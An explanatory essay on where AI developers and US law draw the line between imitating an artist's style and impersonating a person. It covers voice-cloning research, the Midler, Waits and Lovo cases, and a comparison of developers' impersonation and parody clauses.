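# How AI developers draw the line between imitating a style and impersonating a person

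## What counts as a style, and what counts as a person's identity?

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, sound and video from written prompts. Because they learn from very large collections of human work, they can imitate particular people. A chatbot can write a paragraph that reads like a known novelist, an image generator can borrow a known illustrator's colours, and a music generator can come close to a known singer's voice. Much of this is the kind of imitation artists have always practised, but some of it is closer to forgery. Developers, the companies that build these systems, publish rules intended to allow the first kind and stop the second. The rules vary by company and medium, and they change often.

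A *style* is whatever recurs across a person's or a studio's work, such as a palette, a turn of phrase or a rhythm. Genres and schools have styles too, and an individual can have their own style within one, as when a blues guitarist sounds like the blues and also like himself. A *likeness* is the set of features that people recognise a particular person by, chiefly face, body and voice. Psychologists have called the voice an "auditory face", a phrase that Stevenage, Singh and Dixey (2023) use in *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*.

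*Impersonation* means falsely presenting something as coming from, or showing, a real person. Developers differ on whether it requires an intent to deceive. A *digital replica* is a realistic computer-made version of someone's face or voice. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) applies the term to any recording or image "digitally created or manipulated to realistically but falsely depict an individual", with or without that individual's permission. By that definition, the song that the country singer Randy Travis released with the help of AI, after a stroke had limited his speech, contains a replica, and so does "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song in the voices of Drake and The Weeknd that neither man knew about before it came out.

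A replica need not impersonate anyone if its maker is open about what it is. Someone can also impersonate a senator without making a replica, by putting the senator's name at the bottom of a typed statement.

### One singer, four requests

Odile Farrant is an invented singer. She is alive and records slow piano ballads, and her fans know her by a low, breathy voice with almost no vibrato. Four people each ask an AI music generator for something a little closer to her than the last person did. The table lists their requests beside matching ones for an invented painter and an invented senator.

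| What the user wants | The singer | The painter | The senator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre and mood only | A slow, sad piano ballad | A foggy harbour in muted oils | An angry, plain-spoken speech against closing a port |
| Style, by name | A ballad "in the style of Odile Farrant" | A harbour "in the style of" the painter | The text of a speech "in the style of" the senator |
| Recognisable, with an AI label | A new song in a voice that listeners recognise as hers | A new picture that people who know the work would take for the painter's | A recording of a new speech in the senator's voice |
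| Passed off as real | The same song, on sale as her new single | The same picture, on sale as a lost canvas | The same recording, sent to reporters as a leak |

The top row is easy because thousands of people sing slow ballads, and asking for one doesn't identify any particular singer. The bottom row is also easy because the harm is clear however we define style. Buyers are misled, and a single Farrant never made is attributed to her. The senator's version has already happened. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people received it.

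Developers disagree about the two rows in between. A rule that allows the request by name but forbids the recognisable voice works only if a system can produce Farrant's style without her voice. Its appeal is the idea that anyone may use a style, while a voice is part of a person.

### How far style and voice come apart

A singer's style can be partly separated from her identity. In *Classical singers are also proficient in non-classical singing*, trained opera singers performed melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an aria, and ordinary listeners had little trouble telling which was which. The arias were slow and full of vibrato, while the lullabies had less vibrato and probably a breathier sound. *Familiarity and Voice Representation* gives some evidence of what stays the same when style changes. It describes work with professional impersonators that tied a voice's identity mainly to the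 anatomy of the vocal tract, which affects the spacing of the voice's higher resonances. A singer can't change that anatomy the way she can change her vibrato.

Timbre, the quality of a sound apart from its pitch and loudness, makes it hard to class technique as style and anatomy as likeness. Farrant's breathiness, for example, is something she does and also part of how people recognise her. *New objective timbre parameters for classification of voice type and fach* notes that singers and their teachers also use the word for the individual colour of a voice, which makes timbre part of likeness. Yet timbre also shifts with effort and technique, according to *Interpretable Singing Emotion Recognition Using Acoustic and Vocal Technique Features* (2026). To study expression rather than identity, that paper rescaled all 130 of its measurements separately for each singer. This reduced the differences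 between singers but did not eliminate them, and it can only be done by someone who already knows which recordings belong to whom.

A developer also can't rely on a checklist of sounds to define a person's voice. *Familiarity and Voice Representation* reports that no study had found a universal set of acoustic measurements that reliably identifies a human voice. One person's voice varies too much for that. Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018) point out in *Flexible voices* that the same speaker can sound very different when laughing, shouting or whispering, and that listeners have to generalise across these differences.

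Stevenage and colleagues played 54 students clips of twelve celebrities, of professional impersonators doing those celebrities, and of other well-known people matched for sex, rough age and accent. The students told celebrities from impersonators better than chance in all three tasks. But when they heard a single clip and judged whether it was the named celebrity, four of the twelve impersonations fooled them more than half the time. The researchers then measured pitch, hoarseness and several other properties of each voice. On these measures, only five of the twelve impersonations were closer to the celebrity than the matched speaker was, and one of those five was among the four that usually fooled the students.

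The likely reason is that impressionists exaggerate a few mannerisms. The measurements also left out speaking rate, pauses and emphasis, so they may have missed some real resemblance, and the impersonators made themselves easier to recognise by talking about their targets' usual subjects. All of these are closer to style than to anatomy, so it seems that people can recognise a voice as Farrant's because the speaker has her habits, even without her vocal anatomy.

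Cloning software copies the whole voice without separating style from identity. Barrington and colleagues used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings of each. Listeners then heard pairs of clips and judged whether both were of the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices. The clips were of strangers speaking, so the study does not settle how well a cloned song would fool Farrant's fans, but the labelled song in her voice is plainly a realistic request.

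### What a name brings with it

The request by name is harder to judge because the user hasn't said which aspect of Farrant they want. Nagarajan and Dong (2025), in *The Name-Free Gap*, tested what an artist's name adds to a prompt. They gave a small music model a plain description of a track, then the same description with the artist's name added, then the description with a few phrases about the artist's sound. They used software to score how close each result came to the artist's recordings. The name had the strongest effect overall, but the phrases achieved much of the same effect. The evidence is thin. The study covered only two artists and used no human listeners, and on one measure Billie Eilish's name did slightly worse than no name.

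The phrases themselves are more revealing than the scores. A language model wrote them, and the paper prints three for each of ten artists. Nine of the ten are vocal acts, and for every one of the nine the list includes a phrase about the voice, such as "breathy lead timbre" for Eilish. A description of a singer's style turns out to be, in part, a description of her voice. (It is not much of an identification. Taylor Swift and the Beatles both get "warm lead timbre".)

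Coelho (2025), in *The Artist is Present*, shows how the commercial music generator Udio has tried to separate an artist's style from their identity by replacing the word "Radiohead" with tags such as "art rock", "melancholic atmosphere" and "male vocalist". Coelho groups the resemblances that can remain into the sound of the voice or instrument, the way the piece is composed, and the general mood and production, and reports that a single output can have all three. These are one listener's judgements, and the resemblances varied even among songs from the same prompt, where several had the singer's voice but most did not. If that is typical, a developer that approves "in the style of Odile Farrant" does not know whether the song will only share the singer's style or also replicate the singer's voice until it is generated.

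The painter's case looks different because a painting, unlike a voice, is not part of the artist's body. Asking for a picture by the painter's name and asking for a recognisable imitation with a label are the same request, and the results differ only in how well the generator did. Separating the style from the works is still hard, and the U.S. Copyright Office observes that the elements of an artist's style are usually difficult to define apart from a particular piece. Labels are unreliable here too. An anonymous artist told the Office that on 29 November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of McKernan's style, which a searcher could take as genuine without anyone claiming it was.

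Style and likeness are easiest to separate in the senator's case. A typed speech can copy the phrasing without the voice, so likeness is involved only when someone turns the text into audio. Even then, the voice carries a little style, because political speeches have their own cadences, as Barrington and colleagues note. The problem with imitating the senator is that it attributes positions to a politician, and a convincing page of text can do that without audio.

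### Where a developer can set the rule

Once a developer has decided what it thinks of these requests, it can put the decision in three places.

A *usage policy* is a published list of what users may and may not do with a product, and anyone who breaks it can lose access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban impersonation, and the company presents them as one part of a wider set of safeguards.

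*Behaviour instructions* direct the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, publicly sets out how the company wants its models to act. The model gives OpenAI's instructions priority over those of an outside company that has built an app on it, and the app builder's instructions priority over the user's. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that most of the document consists of defaults that app builders and users may override. An app for parody writers could therefore loosen a default that ChatGPT keeps, unless a fixed limit prevents it, but the usage policy would still apply to the app.

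*Product filters* are software around the model that blocks a request before generation or a result after it. They can also block content that the developer's own rules allow, which is called *over-refusal*. The filters and the model can fail separately, so OpenAI (2025) tested an earlier image generator first with the filters alone and then with the chat model's refusals added.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a harbour "in the style of" the living painter. The usage policy applies from the start, but nothing has enforced it yet. The chat model receives the request first, and its behaviour instructions influence whether it declines, agrees, or offers a foggy harbour without using the painter's name. If the request goes forward, it reaches the filters, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks, safeguards and test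 results. This one dates from September 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for version 2.6.) Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model checks it against policy. A second model, the monitor, then checks the text and any picture the user has uploaded. After the generator makes the image, the monitor checks it before the user receives it.

What a filter can catch depends on whether it checks the prompt or the output. A prompt filter can find an artist's name, but the name is there whether the user wants Farrant's chord changes or her voice, so the filter tends to treat both requests alike. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports a rule of this kind in March 2026, when OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 blocked audio prompts meant to imitate living artists. An output filter could in principle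 allow the chord changes and block the voice, but it would have to recognise the voice, which is difficult.

No filter can distinguish the labelled picture from the one passed off as a lost canvas, because they are the same file when the picture is generated. The user removes the label later, elsewhere, and then only the usage policy still applies out of the three kinds of rule. OpenAI adds metadata about the image's origin and an invisible watermark, both meant to stay with the image. A buyer who knows to look for them may learn that a machine made the picture.

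## What does the law protect?

American law has no single rule about imitating an artist. Copyright covers works, such as a painting or a recorded song. The right of publicity, which exists mostly in state law, covers the commercial use of a person's identity. Neither covers a style as such. The hard cases are those where an AI system copies no particular work but still produces something people recognise as a particular person's.

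### Works and styles

Copyright protects how an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The law firm Schwabe traces the U.S. Copyright Office's view of personal style to this principle, which is in section 102(b) of the Copyright Act.

Anyone who sues for infringement has to show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the parts of it that copyright protects. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), a case about AI voice clones, Judge J. Paul Oetken explains that courts set aside the unprotected elements and ask whether an ordinary observer would recognise what remains as taken from the original. An AI picture can use fog, harbours and muted oils, because copyright doesn't protect them. If it also repeats the arrangement of boats and figures from a particular painting, it starts to look like a copy of that painting. A user who has never seen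 the original may not realise this.

The rule for sound recordings is looser. The owner of a recording controls copies of the actual sounds in it, but section 114(b) of the Act lets anyone make a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely. The song has its own copyright, so an imitator still needs permission to use Odile Farrant's words and melody. How someone made the sounds matters more than how similar they are. An earlier court held that turning CDs into MP3 files was copying, and that a "slight, humanly undetectable difference" was no excuse. Oetken left open what would happen if a voice clone generated a perfect copy of a recording from scratch, with the same words and sound.

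Many artists asked the US Copyright Office to recommend protection for style, but it declined in its 2024 report. *US Copyright Office recommends new right to protect against 'deepfakes'*, by the Australian licensing body Copyright Agency, quotes the Office's reasons that existing laws may already work against "unfair or deceptive copying of artistic style" and that there are policy reasons not to turn style into something like property. These laws include the Copyright Act and the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed. They can help a painter when someone copies a painting or puts the painter's name on a fake. They offer little protection against large numbers of honestly labelled pictures in the painter's style, which could take more work away from the painter than one forgery would.

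### Two singers who turned down commercials

The right of publicity lets a person whose identity has commercial value control its commercial use. In two decisions applying California law, the federal appeals court for the western states extended this right to imitations of a singer's voice.

The first case began in 1985, when Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, set out to make nineteen television commercials with hit songs of the 1970s. It tried to hire the original singers, and used soundalikes for the ten songs whose singers it couldn't get. Bette Midler's manager said no. As Noonan (1988) recounts in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, the agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years. It played her Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial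 used neither Midler's name nor her picture. People told both women that the commercial sounded like Midler. The trial judge likened the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief", but he knew of no law against imitating a voice and ruled for them.

The appeals court reversed that ruling. Noonan reasoned that copyright law did not bar Midler's claim, because a voice is not fixed in any medium and she was not claiming rights to the song. Nancy Sinatra had lost a similar case in 1970 over "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" because she was in effect claiming rights to a song that the same agency had paid to use.

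The agency had copied no recording, but Noonan said it had taken part of Midler's identity. Her voice was plainly worth something to the agency, since it had asked her to sing, and its value was what the market would have paid her. He relied on an earlier case about a cigarette commercial that showed a racing driver's car. The driver's features weren't visible, but some viewers recognised the car's markings and concluded that he was inside. Noonan reasoned that if a car's markings could identify someone, a singing voice certainly could.

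The holding in Midler v. Ford Motor Co. covers only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. California's publicity statute did not help Midler because it prohibited the use of a person's own "voice", and the voice in the commercial belonged to Ula Hedwig, the singer hired to imitate her. Midler's claim rested on judge-made law alone, and the court decided only that it could go to trial.

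The second case did reach a jury. In 1988 the agency Tracy-Locke wrote a radio commercial for a new flavour of Doritos, modelled on Tom Waits's "Step Right Up", a parody of advertising. Waits had often said in interviews that musicians should not do commercials. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, Boochever (1992) describes how the agency first tried a singer with a deep, bluesy voice, whom the executives disliked. It then found Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting his imitation of Waits. The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he probably sounded too much like Waits to get the job, but he was hired. At the recording session the executive producer asked him to tone the imitation down, but neither the client nor the creative team liked the result. On the day of release the agency's lawyer advised that there was a serious risk of a lawsuit, but that it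 would have no merit because a singer's style is not protected.

The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the use of his voice. It added $100,000 for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, but the appeals court struck out that award because it duplicated the other damages.

On appeal, the defendants argued that they had copied Waits's style, not his voice, and that the trial judge should have explained the difference to the jury in detail. The trial judge had instead told jurors that Waits could win only if people familiar with his voice believed he was the singer, and that it was not enough for the commercial to remind them of him. Appeals judge Boochever found that instruction sufficient.

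Under this instruction, jurors only have to decide whether people who know the singer were fooled, without separating technique from anatomy. But the defendants' experts testified that recognition depends partly on what a listener expects, and that a similar style makes a voice easier to recognise. The experiment with celebrity impersonators described earlier gives them some support, since several impressions fooled listeners without being acoustically close to the target. Boochever replied that the experts' distinction between a distinctive voice and an identifiable one had no basis in law. A mimic who relied mostly on Farrant's habits might therefore still lose if those habits were enough to convince her fans.

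### When the imitator is software

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. Lovo sells a subscription service that reads text aloud in synthetic voices. According to the actors' complaint, people working for Lovo approached them through the freelance marketplace Fiverr without saying who they were. Lehrman received $1,200 for recordings meant for "research purposes only", and Sage $400 for what the buyer called internal test scripts. Lovo then sold clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. The actors found out when they heard Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast he had never worked on.

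Lovo asked the court to throw the case out, and in July 2025 Oetken dismissed most of the federal claims but let the main state claims continue. At that stage a judge must assume the complaint is true, so Oetken decided only which claims the law allows the actors to bring and left the question of what Lovo did for later.

The copyright claim over the clones' output failed, as it would against a human impressionist, because the clones were saying new words and section 114(b) permits imitation of a recording. Sage could still sue Lovo for playing investors a clip of her real recording. Judge Oetken dismissed the claim that training the software on the recordings was infringement, because the actors had not explained in their complaint what training involves, but he allowed them to try again.

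Trademark law came closer to helping them. The Lanham Act prohibits false suggestions of endorsement, and celebrities have used it to protect their faces and voices. Oetken accepted that a voice can work like a trademark and that its owner need not be famous. But a trademark identifies where a product comes from, and voice actors sell their voices as the product. He compared the voices to photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar. Ruth's daughters had sued over the photographs and lost, because the pictures showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. Oetken also considered actors who happen to sound like Lehrman. The Lanham Act doesn't require intent, so on the plaintiffs' theory Lehrman could sue them for speaking normally.

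The claim that fitted best was under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo pointed out that New York had added a provision on digital replicas of dead people in 2021, and argued that the legislature must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a portrait. New York also allows only a year to sue after first publication, but Oetken let the case go ahead, partly because a clone keeps producing new recordings, which may restart that one-year period.

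Changing the actors' names did not help Lovo either. New York courts reject claims over fictional characters who merely share some of a person's traits, but Judge Oetken thought this case was different because Lovo had allegedly copied the voices "whole cloth" rather than just borrowing attributes such as tone or pitch. This is close to the distinction between likeness and style, and the statute he was applying includes the word "voice".

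The word "voice" in New York's law therefore covers a clone, while in California's law, as the court read it in 1988, it did not cover Hedwig's imitation. The difference may be that Hedwig sang with her own vocal cords, while Lovo allegedly built its clones from recordings of the actors. Oetken did not have to decide whether a human mimic would also break the New York law.

### The dead, parody and a federal bill

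The United States has no federal right of publicity, and not every state has one, as the National Law Review notes in its account of the Lovo ruling. The states that have one differ on its scope.

State laws differ on whether protection continues after death. New York's sections 50 and 51 protect only the living, but section 50-f, added in 2021, covers digital replicas of the dead. California already had a separate statute protecting the names, voices and likenesses of dead people when the court decided Midler's case.

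The First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, is the main legal protection for parody. California's Supreme Court wrote in 2001 that the right of publicity does not protect people from "caricature, parody and satire", and New York's law does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. Noonan distinguished uses by their purpose, so an "informative or cultural" use is immune and one that merely exploits the person is not. That distinction is hard to apply to a comic song that also makes money. The US Copyright Office reports that courts in different states use at least five balancing tests and reach conflicting results on similar facts.

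The Office's 2024 report proposed a federal right that would protect everyone, famous or not, during their lifetime against anyone who knowingly distributes unauthorised replicas of them. People could license their voice or face but not sell the right itself, and most licences would last no more than five or ten years. After its licence expired, a record label could keep selling songs it had already made with a singer's replica but could not make new ones. Online platforms would avoid liability if they promptly removed replicas they knew to be unauthorised. Congress would leave stricter state laws in place, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*.

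OpenAI wanted similar protection for companies that make the tools. It asked the Copyright Office for a safe harbour covering developers that don't induce users to make replicas without consent and that take "proactive steps to monitor and mitigate harmful uses". Under such a law, a developer's own rules and filters would be part of its legal defence.

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act is a bill in Congress. It would give every individual a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones, as Donaldson (2026) explains in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. Platforms would have to take down unauthorised replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*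 (2026).

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* records that three members, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised free-speech concerns, and that a fourth, Alex Padilla, commented on the obligations for platforms. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September.

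Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms. The worry about censorship has some force, because a platform that risks liability for leaving a replica up, but not for taking a parody down, has a reason to remove both.

A state law can also cover a single profession. New York requires clear written consent for an AI replica of a fashion model's face, body or voice, separate from the model's contract with an agency. The consent must state the purpose, the pay and how long the use will last, according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman (2026).

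### The four requests in court

None of these laws prohibits asking a generator for a slow, sad ballad or an image of a foggy harbour. The only risk is that the generator happens to reproduce an existing work.

Asking for a ballad "in the style of Odile Farrant" is also lawful in itself, because nobody owns her style. The developer faces more legal risk if it advertises with her name, which New York's law would cover. It also faces more risk if the user asks only for her style and the generator produces her voice, as Udio's sometimes seemed to do with Radiohead's singer. The California cases require deliberate imitation, but it isn't clear whose intention would count when the user never asked for the voice and the developer never chose it.

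Whether Farrant has a claim over the labelled song in her recognisable voice depends mostly on the state. If someone sells it in New York without her written consent, she has a good claim. The label is no obvious defence there, because the statute doesn't require deception, and Lovo had openly marketed its voices as clones. In California, a jury given the instructions from Waits's case would decide whether people who knew her voice believed she was singing, and a clear label might keep them from believing it. The California cases were also about commercials for other products, and a court might treat a song released in its own right as artistic expression. In a state with no right of publicity, she may have no claim. Even in New York, a fan who gives the song away would be harder to sue, because the statute covers only advertising and trade.

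The painter has no comparable claim over a labelled imitation in any of these places, unless it copies a particular canvas. The NO FAKES Act wouldn't change that, because a painting in someone's manner is not a replica of their voice or appearance. The bill could help the senator. The labelled recording is otherwise difficult to challenge because it is commentary on public affairs, isn't used to sell anything, and imitates someone who is not a professional singer.

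The singer and the painter have stronger claims if the work is passed off as real. Farrant could rely on New York's statute, the California cases or the Lanham Act's ban on false endorsement. The painter could object to the use of a name to sell a forgery, and the buyer could sue for fraud. The deception helps the senator's claim much less. Someone who sends reporters a fake leak is not advertising or selling anything, so the right of publicity fits badly, even though the damage could be far greater. Defamation is a more likely claim. The senator would have to show that the invented speech was damaging and, as a public official, that the sender acted with "actual malice", meaning that they knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Actual malice should be easy to prove against the person who made the recording.

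## What do developers' usage policies prohibit?

A developer's usage policy is part of a contract, so it can set one rule for all users, whatever their local law. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) explains that companies make these policies binding by putting them in their terms of service or in the licence for a downloadable model. A company could therefore forbid imitation that no court would stop, such as copying a living painter's style. But the major developers' general policies mostly don't restrict style and focus on identity.

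### What makes an imitation a breach

Google and Anthropic prohibit impersonation intended to mislead people. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (17 December 2024) prohibits "Impersonating an individual (living or dead) without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Someone who posts a fake recording as a joke and expects everyone to get it doesn't break that rule, even if the recording fools a few people.

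Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans impersonating real people or organisations "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A separate clause on elections covers content that falsely appears to come from a candidate or official, including fabricated statements and synthetic media that the user hasn't disclosed as such. In 2024, Klyman counted Anthropic among the developers that banned political campaigning and lobbying altogether. Anthropic's current policy has no such general ban and targets deceptive political activity, such as hidden sponsorship and faked endorsements.

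SpaceXSI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, was called xAI until recently. Its acceptable use policy of 14 August 2026 prohibits violating someone's privacy or right of publicity, and its examples include "Deceptively impersonating a real person" and portraying a person in a false light (SpaceXSI, 2026). In January 2025 xAI had a much shorter rule against violating "a person's privacy or their right to publicity". Because deception is only an example in the 2026 policy, a user could also break the policy without deceiving anyone, by selling a labelled replica of a person in a state whose publicity law forbids it.

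OpenAI's main clause on impersonation, in its policy of 20 November 2026, prohibits using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The clause is in a section on privacy. A separate section on manipulation bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", but OpenAI doesn't define "impersonation". The previous version of the policy had the same likeness clause, word for word, and the November revision was mostly about other matters, such as using OpenAI's output to train rival models.

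Microsoft relies more heavily on consent. Version 2.0 of its code of conduct for business customers, from April 2025, forbids them to impersonate anyone "without explicit and valid consent" and requires consent for chatbots that are "personas of specific people". Customers may not simulate the voice or image of politicians and government officials "even with their consent". If a senator lost the ability to speak, the senator's office could not use Microsoft's business services to recreate the voice for a speech, even if the speech deceived nobody. Microsoft's general rules on election content, however, prohibit AI-generated audio, video and images that "deceptively" fake a person's appearance, voice or actions. Whether Microsoft accepts an honest synthetic speech seems to depend on which of its rules apply to the user.

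Meta's impersonation clause combines the ideas of consent and deception. Its *Use policy* for Llama 3, a model that people can download and run themselves, bars impersonating another individual "without consent, authorization, or legal right", and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same wording. In the Llama 3 policy, the clause appears in a list of ways to "Intentionally deceive or mislead others", so a user who is open about the imitation can argue that it doesn't apply. If free-speech law protects a parody, the parodist arguably also has a "legal right" to make it without anyone's consent.

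The French developer Mistral treats impersonation as a form of fraud. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) lists it beside phishing and financial scams, and has a general ban on invading privacy. Mistral may since have added a consent rule, but the only evidence comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Privacy Violation Prohibition* quotes a May 2026 version of the policy in which the privacy clause also covers "using someone else's likeness or voice" without prior consent. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) records the changes that took effect on 11 June, and that sentence isn't among the three that Mistral altered. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), for customers who get its models through other companies, do forbid cloning voices "without explicit consent".

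Mistral's 2025 policy, including its impersonation clause, doesn't apply to its open-source models, or to its products when they run on a customer's own computers. Meta, by contrast, requires anyone who downloads a Llama model to accept its impersonation clause.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, restricts images of real people mainly on the basis of harm. Its *Community Guidelines* prohibit images of real people, "famous or otherwise", that someone could use to harass, defame or otherwise harm them. They also prohibit "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", which could include much political satire. The company reserves the right to punish users who violate only the "spirit" of the guidelines. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) also prohibit users from intentionally misleading people about an image's "nature or source". Users who edit an uploaded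 picture or make a video must get any "necessary permission" from the people depicted, but the terms have no such rule for still images made from text.

Adobe's user guidelines ban "Impersonating other people or entities" without conditions. But Adobe (2026) lists this next to false profile information and fake engagement, so the ban may be mainly about accounts. The guidelines cover generated content separately, by banning violations of other people's copyright, privacy or publicity rights.

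The Chinese developers Baidu and DeepSeek also prohibited content "damaging the honor and interests of the state" when Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in April 2024. A mocking imitation of an official could conceivably break this rule even if everyone knew it was fake. Both companies may have changed their terms since then.

The table compares the clauses on imitating real people. "Not stated" means that the clause doesn't specify whether it covers the dead.

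| Developer | What triggers the ban | The dead | Exceptions | Is style mentioned? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No consent, plus possible confusion; "impersonation" separately | Not stated | Approved partners, case by case | No | 20 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Deception | Not stated | Disclosed parody, satire or fiction | No | Undated |
| Google | Deception without disclosure | Covered | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, or substantial public benefit, if Google agrees | No | 17 December 2024 |
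| SpaceXSI | Deception, or breach of publicity rights | Not stated | None | No | 14 August 2026 |
| Microsoft (business code) | No consent; depiction itself for politicians and officials | Not stated | Building and testing safety systems | No | 1 April 2025 |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No consent, authorisation or legal right | Not stated | None beyond those conditions | Not in the impersonation clause | 2025 |
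| Mistral AI | Fraud; possibly lack of consent since May 2026 | Not stated | None | No | 28 November 2025, since amended |
| Midjourney | Potential harm; misleading people; no permission, for edits and video | Not stated | None | Only the style of its own images | 27 May 2026 (terms) |
| Adobe | Impersonation; breach of publicity rights | Not stated | None | No | 15 May 2026 |

Of these policies, only Google's mentions dead people. A rule against deception can easily cover them because it also protects the audience. A consent rule is harder to apply, since the dead can't give consent. OpenAI's clause concerns likenesses used without "their consent", and the policy doesn't mention heirs or estates. Read literally, the clause prohibits any confusing replica of a dead person, but OpenAI presents it as a privacy rule, which suggests that the company was thinking of the living.

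### How the policies reach style

The word "style" does not appear in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or SpaceXSI, or in Microsoft's business code, Mistral's 2025 policy or Adobe's guidelines. Midjourney's terms contain the phrase "art style", but only in a warning that the look of the company's own images may change.

These policies do ban infringing intellectual property. Copyright does not protect style, so a user who asks for a foggy harbour in the living painter's manner breaks that ban only if the picture copies something from a particular painting. The companies could have written a broader rule for artists, but in these documents they chose to follow the law.

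The intellectual property clauses differ in small ways that could matter to the painter. OpenAI prohibits "attempts to infringe", so a user who tries to copy a canvas breaks the rule even if the generator fails, though one who gets a near-copy by accident arguably doesn't. Midjourney also prohibits trying to infringe. According to Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements*, its terms used to mention legal action only where an infringement had cost Midjourney money. That wording suggests the company was protecting itself at least as much as artists. Adobe's guidelines warn that typing a prompt "designed to generate" infringing content may itself be a violation.

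Anthropic also bans plagiarism, which, unlike copyright infringement, can involve work that is out of copyright. Plagiarism still doesn't describe imitation very well, because a plagiarist presents someone else's work as their own. A forger passes off their own work as someone else's, and an honest imitator does neither.

None of this tells a user what a product will agree to make, because its filters can be stricter than the policy.

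### Parody and other exceptions

Only Anthropic's policy exempts parody by name, and the exemption requires clear disclosure. It is useful to a comedian who writes an absurd speech for the senator and posts it under the heading "Parody", but less useful to a deadpan satirist who leaves readers to notice the joke. A deadpan piece might still be acceptable, since the ban applies only to impersonation meant to mislead, but its author would have to persuade Anthropic that it wasn't meant to.

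Google's exceptions cover more kinds of work but are less certain. The company "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A documentary maker who wants to recreate a dead politician's voice without telling viewers could ask for an exception, but Google wouldn't have to grant it.

OpenAI's policy has no exception for parody or art, but the company can exempt particular partners after reviewing the use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Its published example concerns national security and law enforcement, but the wording does not limit exemptions to those fields. Klyman warned that private contracts of this kind can mislead the public, who see only the general policy and may assume it applies to everyone.

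### A labelled replica without consent

Suppose someone makes a new song in Farrant's voice without asking her and posts it with the words "AI-generated, not Odile Farrant". Google's impersonation clause permits this because the user has disclosed that the song is AI-generated and isn't trying to deceive anybody. Anthropic's clause also permits it. The song isn't parody, satire or fiction, but it doesn't need the exemption for those because the user hasn't falsely attributed it to Farrant.

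OpenAI's clause supports two readings. On the lenient reading, the song is allowed because the label prevents confusion. One argument for this reading is that OpenAI could have ended the clause at "consent" if it had wanted to ban every replica made without consent. On the strict reading, the song is banned because it could confuse someone who hears it without the label. The words about authenticity would still serve to allow a cartoon of the senator or an unconvincing impression of Farrant. The separate ban on impersonation doesn't settle the question. It appears in a list with deceit, fraud and scams, so it probably concerns deception too, but OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

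The strict reading gives Farrant better protection, since people can easily cut a label from a post. It would also make the clause close to a ban on realistic replicas made without consent. Barrington and colleagues found that clones usually pass for the real speaker, so almost any good one could confuse somebody once its label was removed.

The label's wording also matters, because listeners can learn from "Made with AI" that software produced the voice, but not whether Farrant approved. Randy Travis approved his AI-assisted song, so a fan could reasonably assume that Farrant had too. Google requires "explicit disclosure" without specifying what the user must disclose. Microsoft's code is clearer, requiring customers to make it unlikely that people will believe generated content is authentic or attribute it to a particular person who hasn't consented.

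### Who decides what could confuse

OpenAI's clause also doesn't specify whose confusion counts, whereas the trial judge in the Waits case specified a group of listeners. Farrant's fans might notice that the breaths fall in the wrong places, while a casual listener would notice nothing. The policy gives no examples of confusing or harmless replicas.

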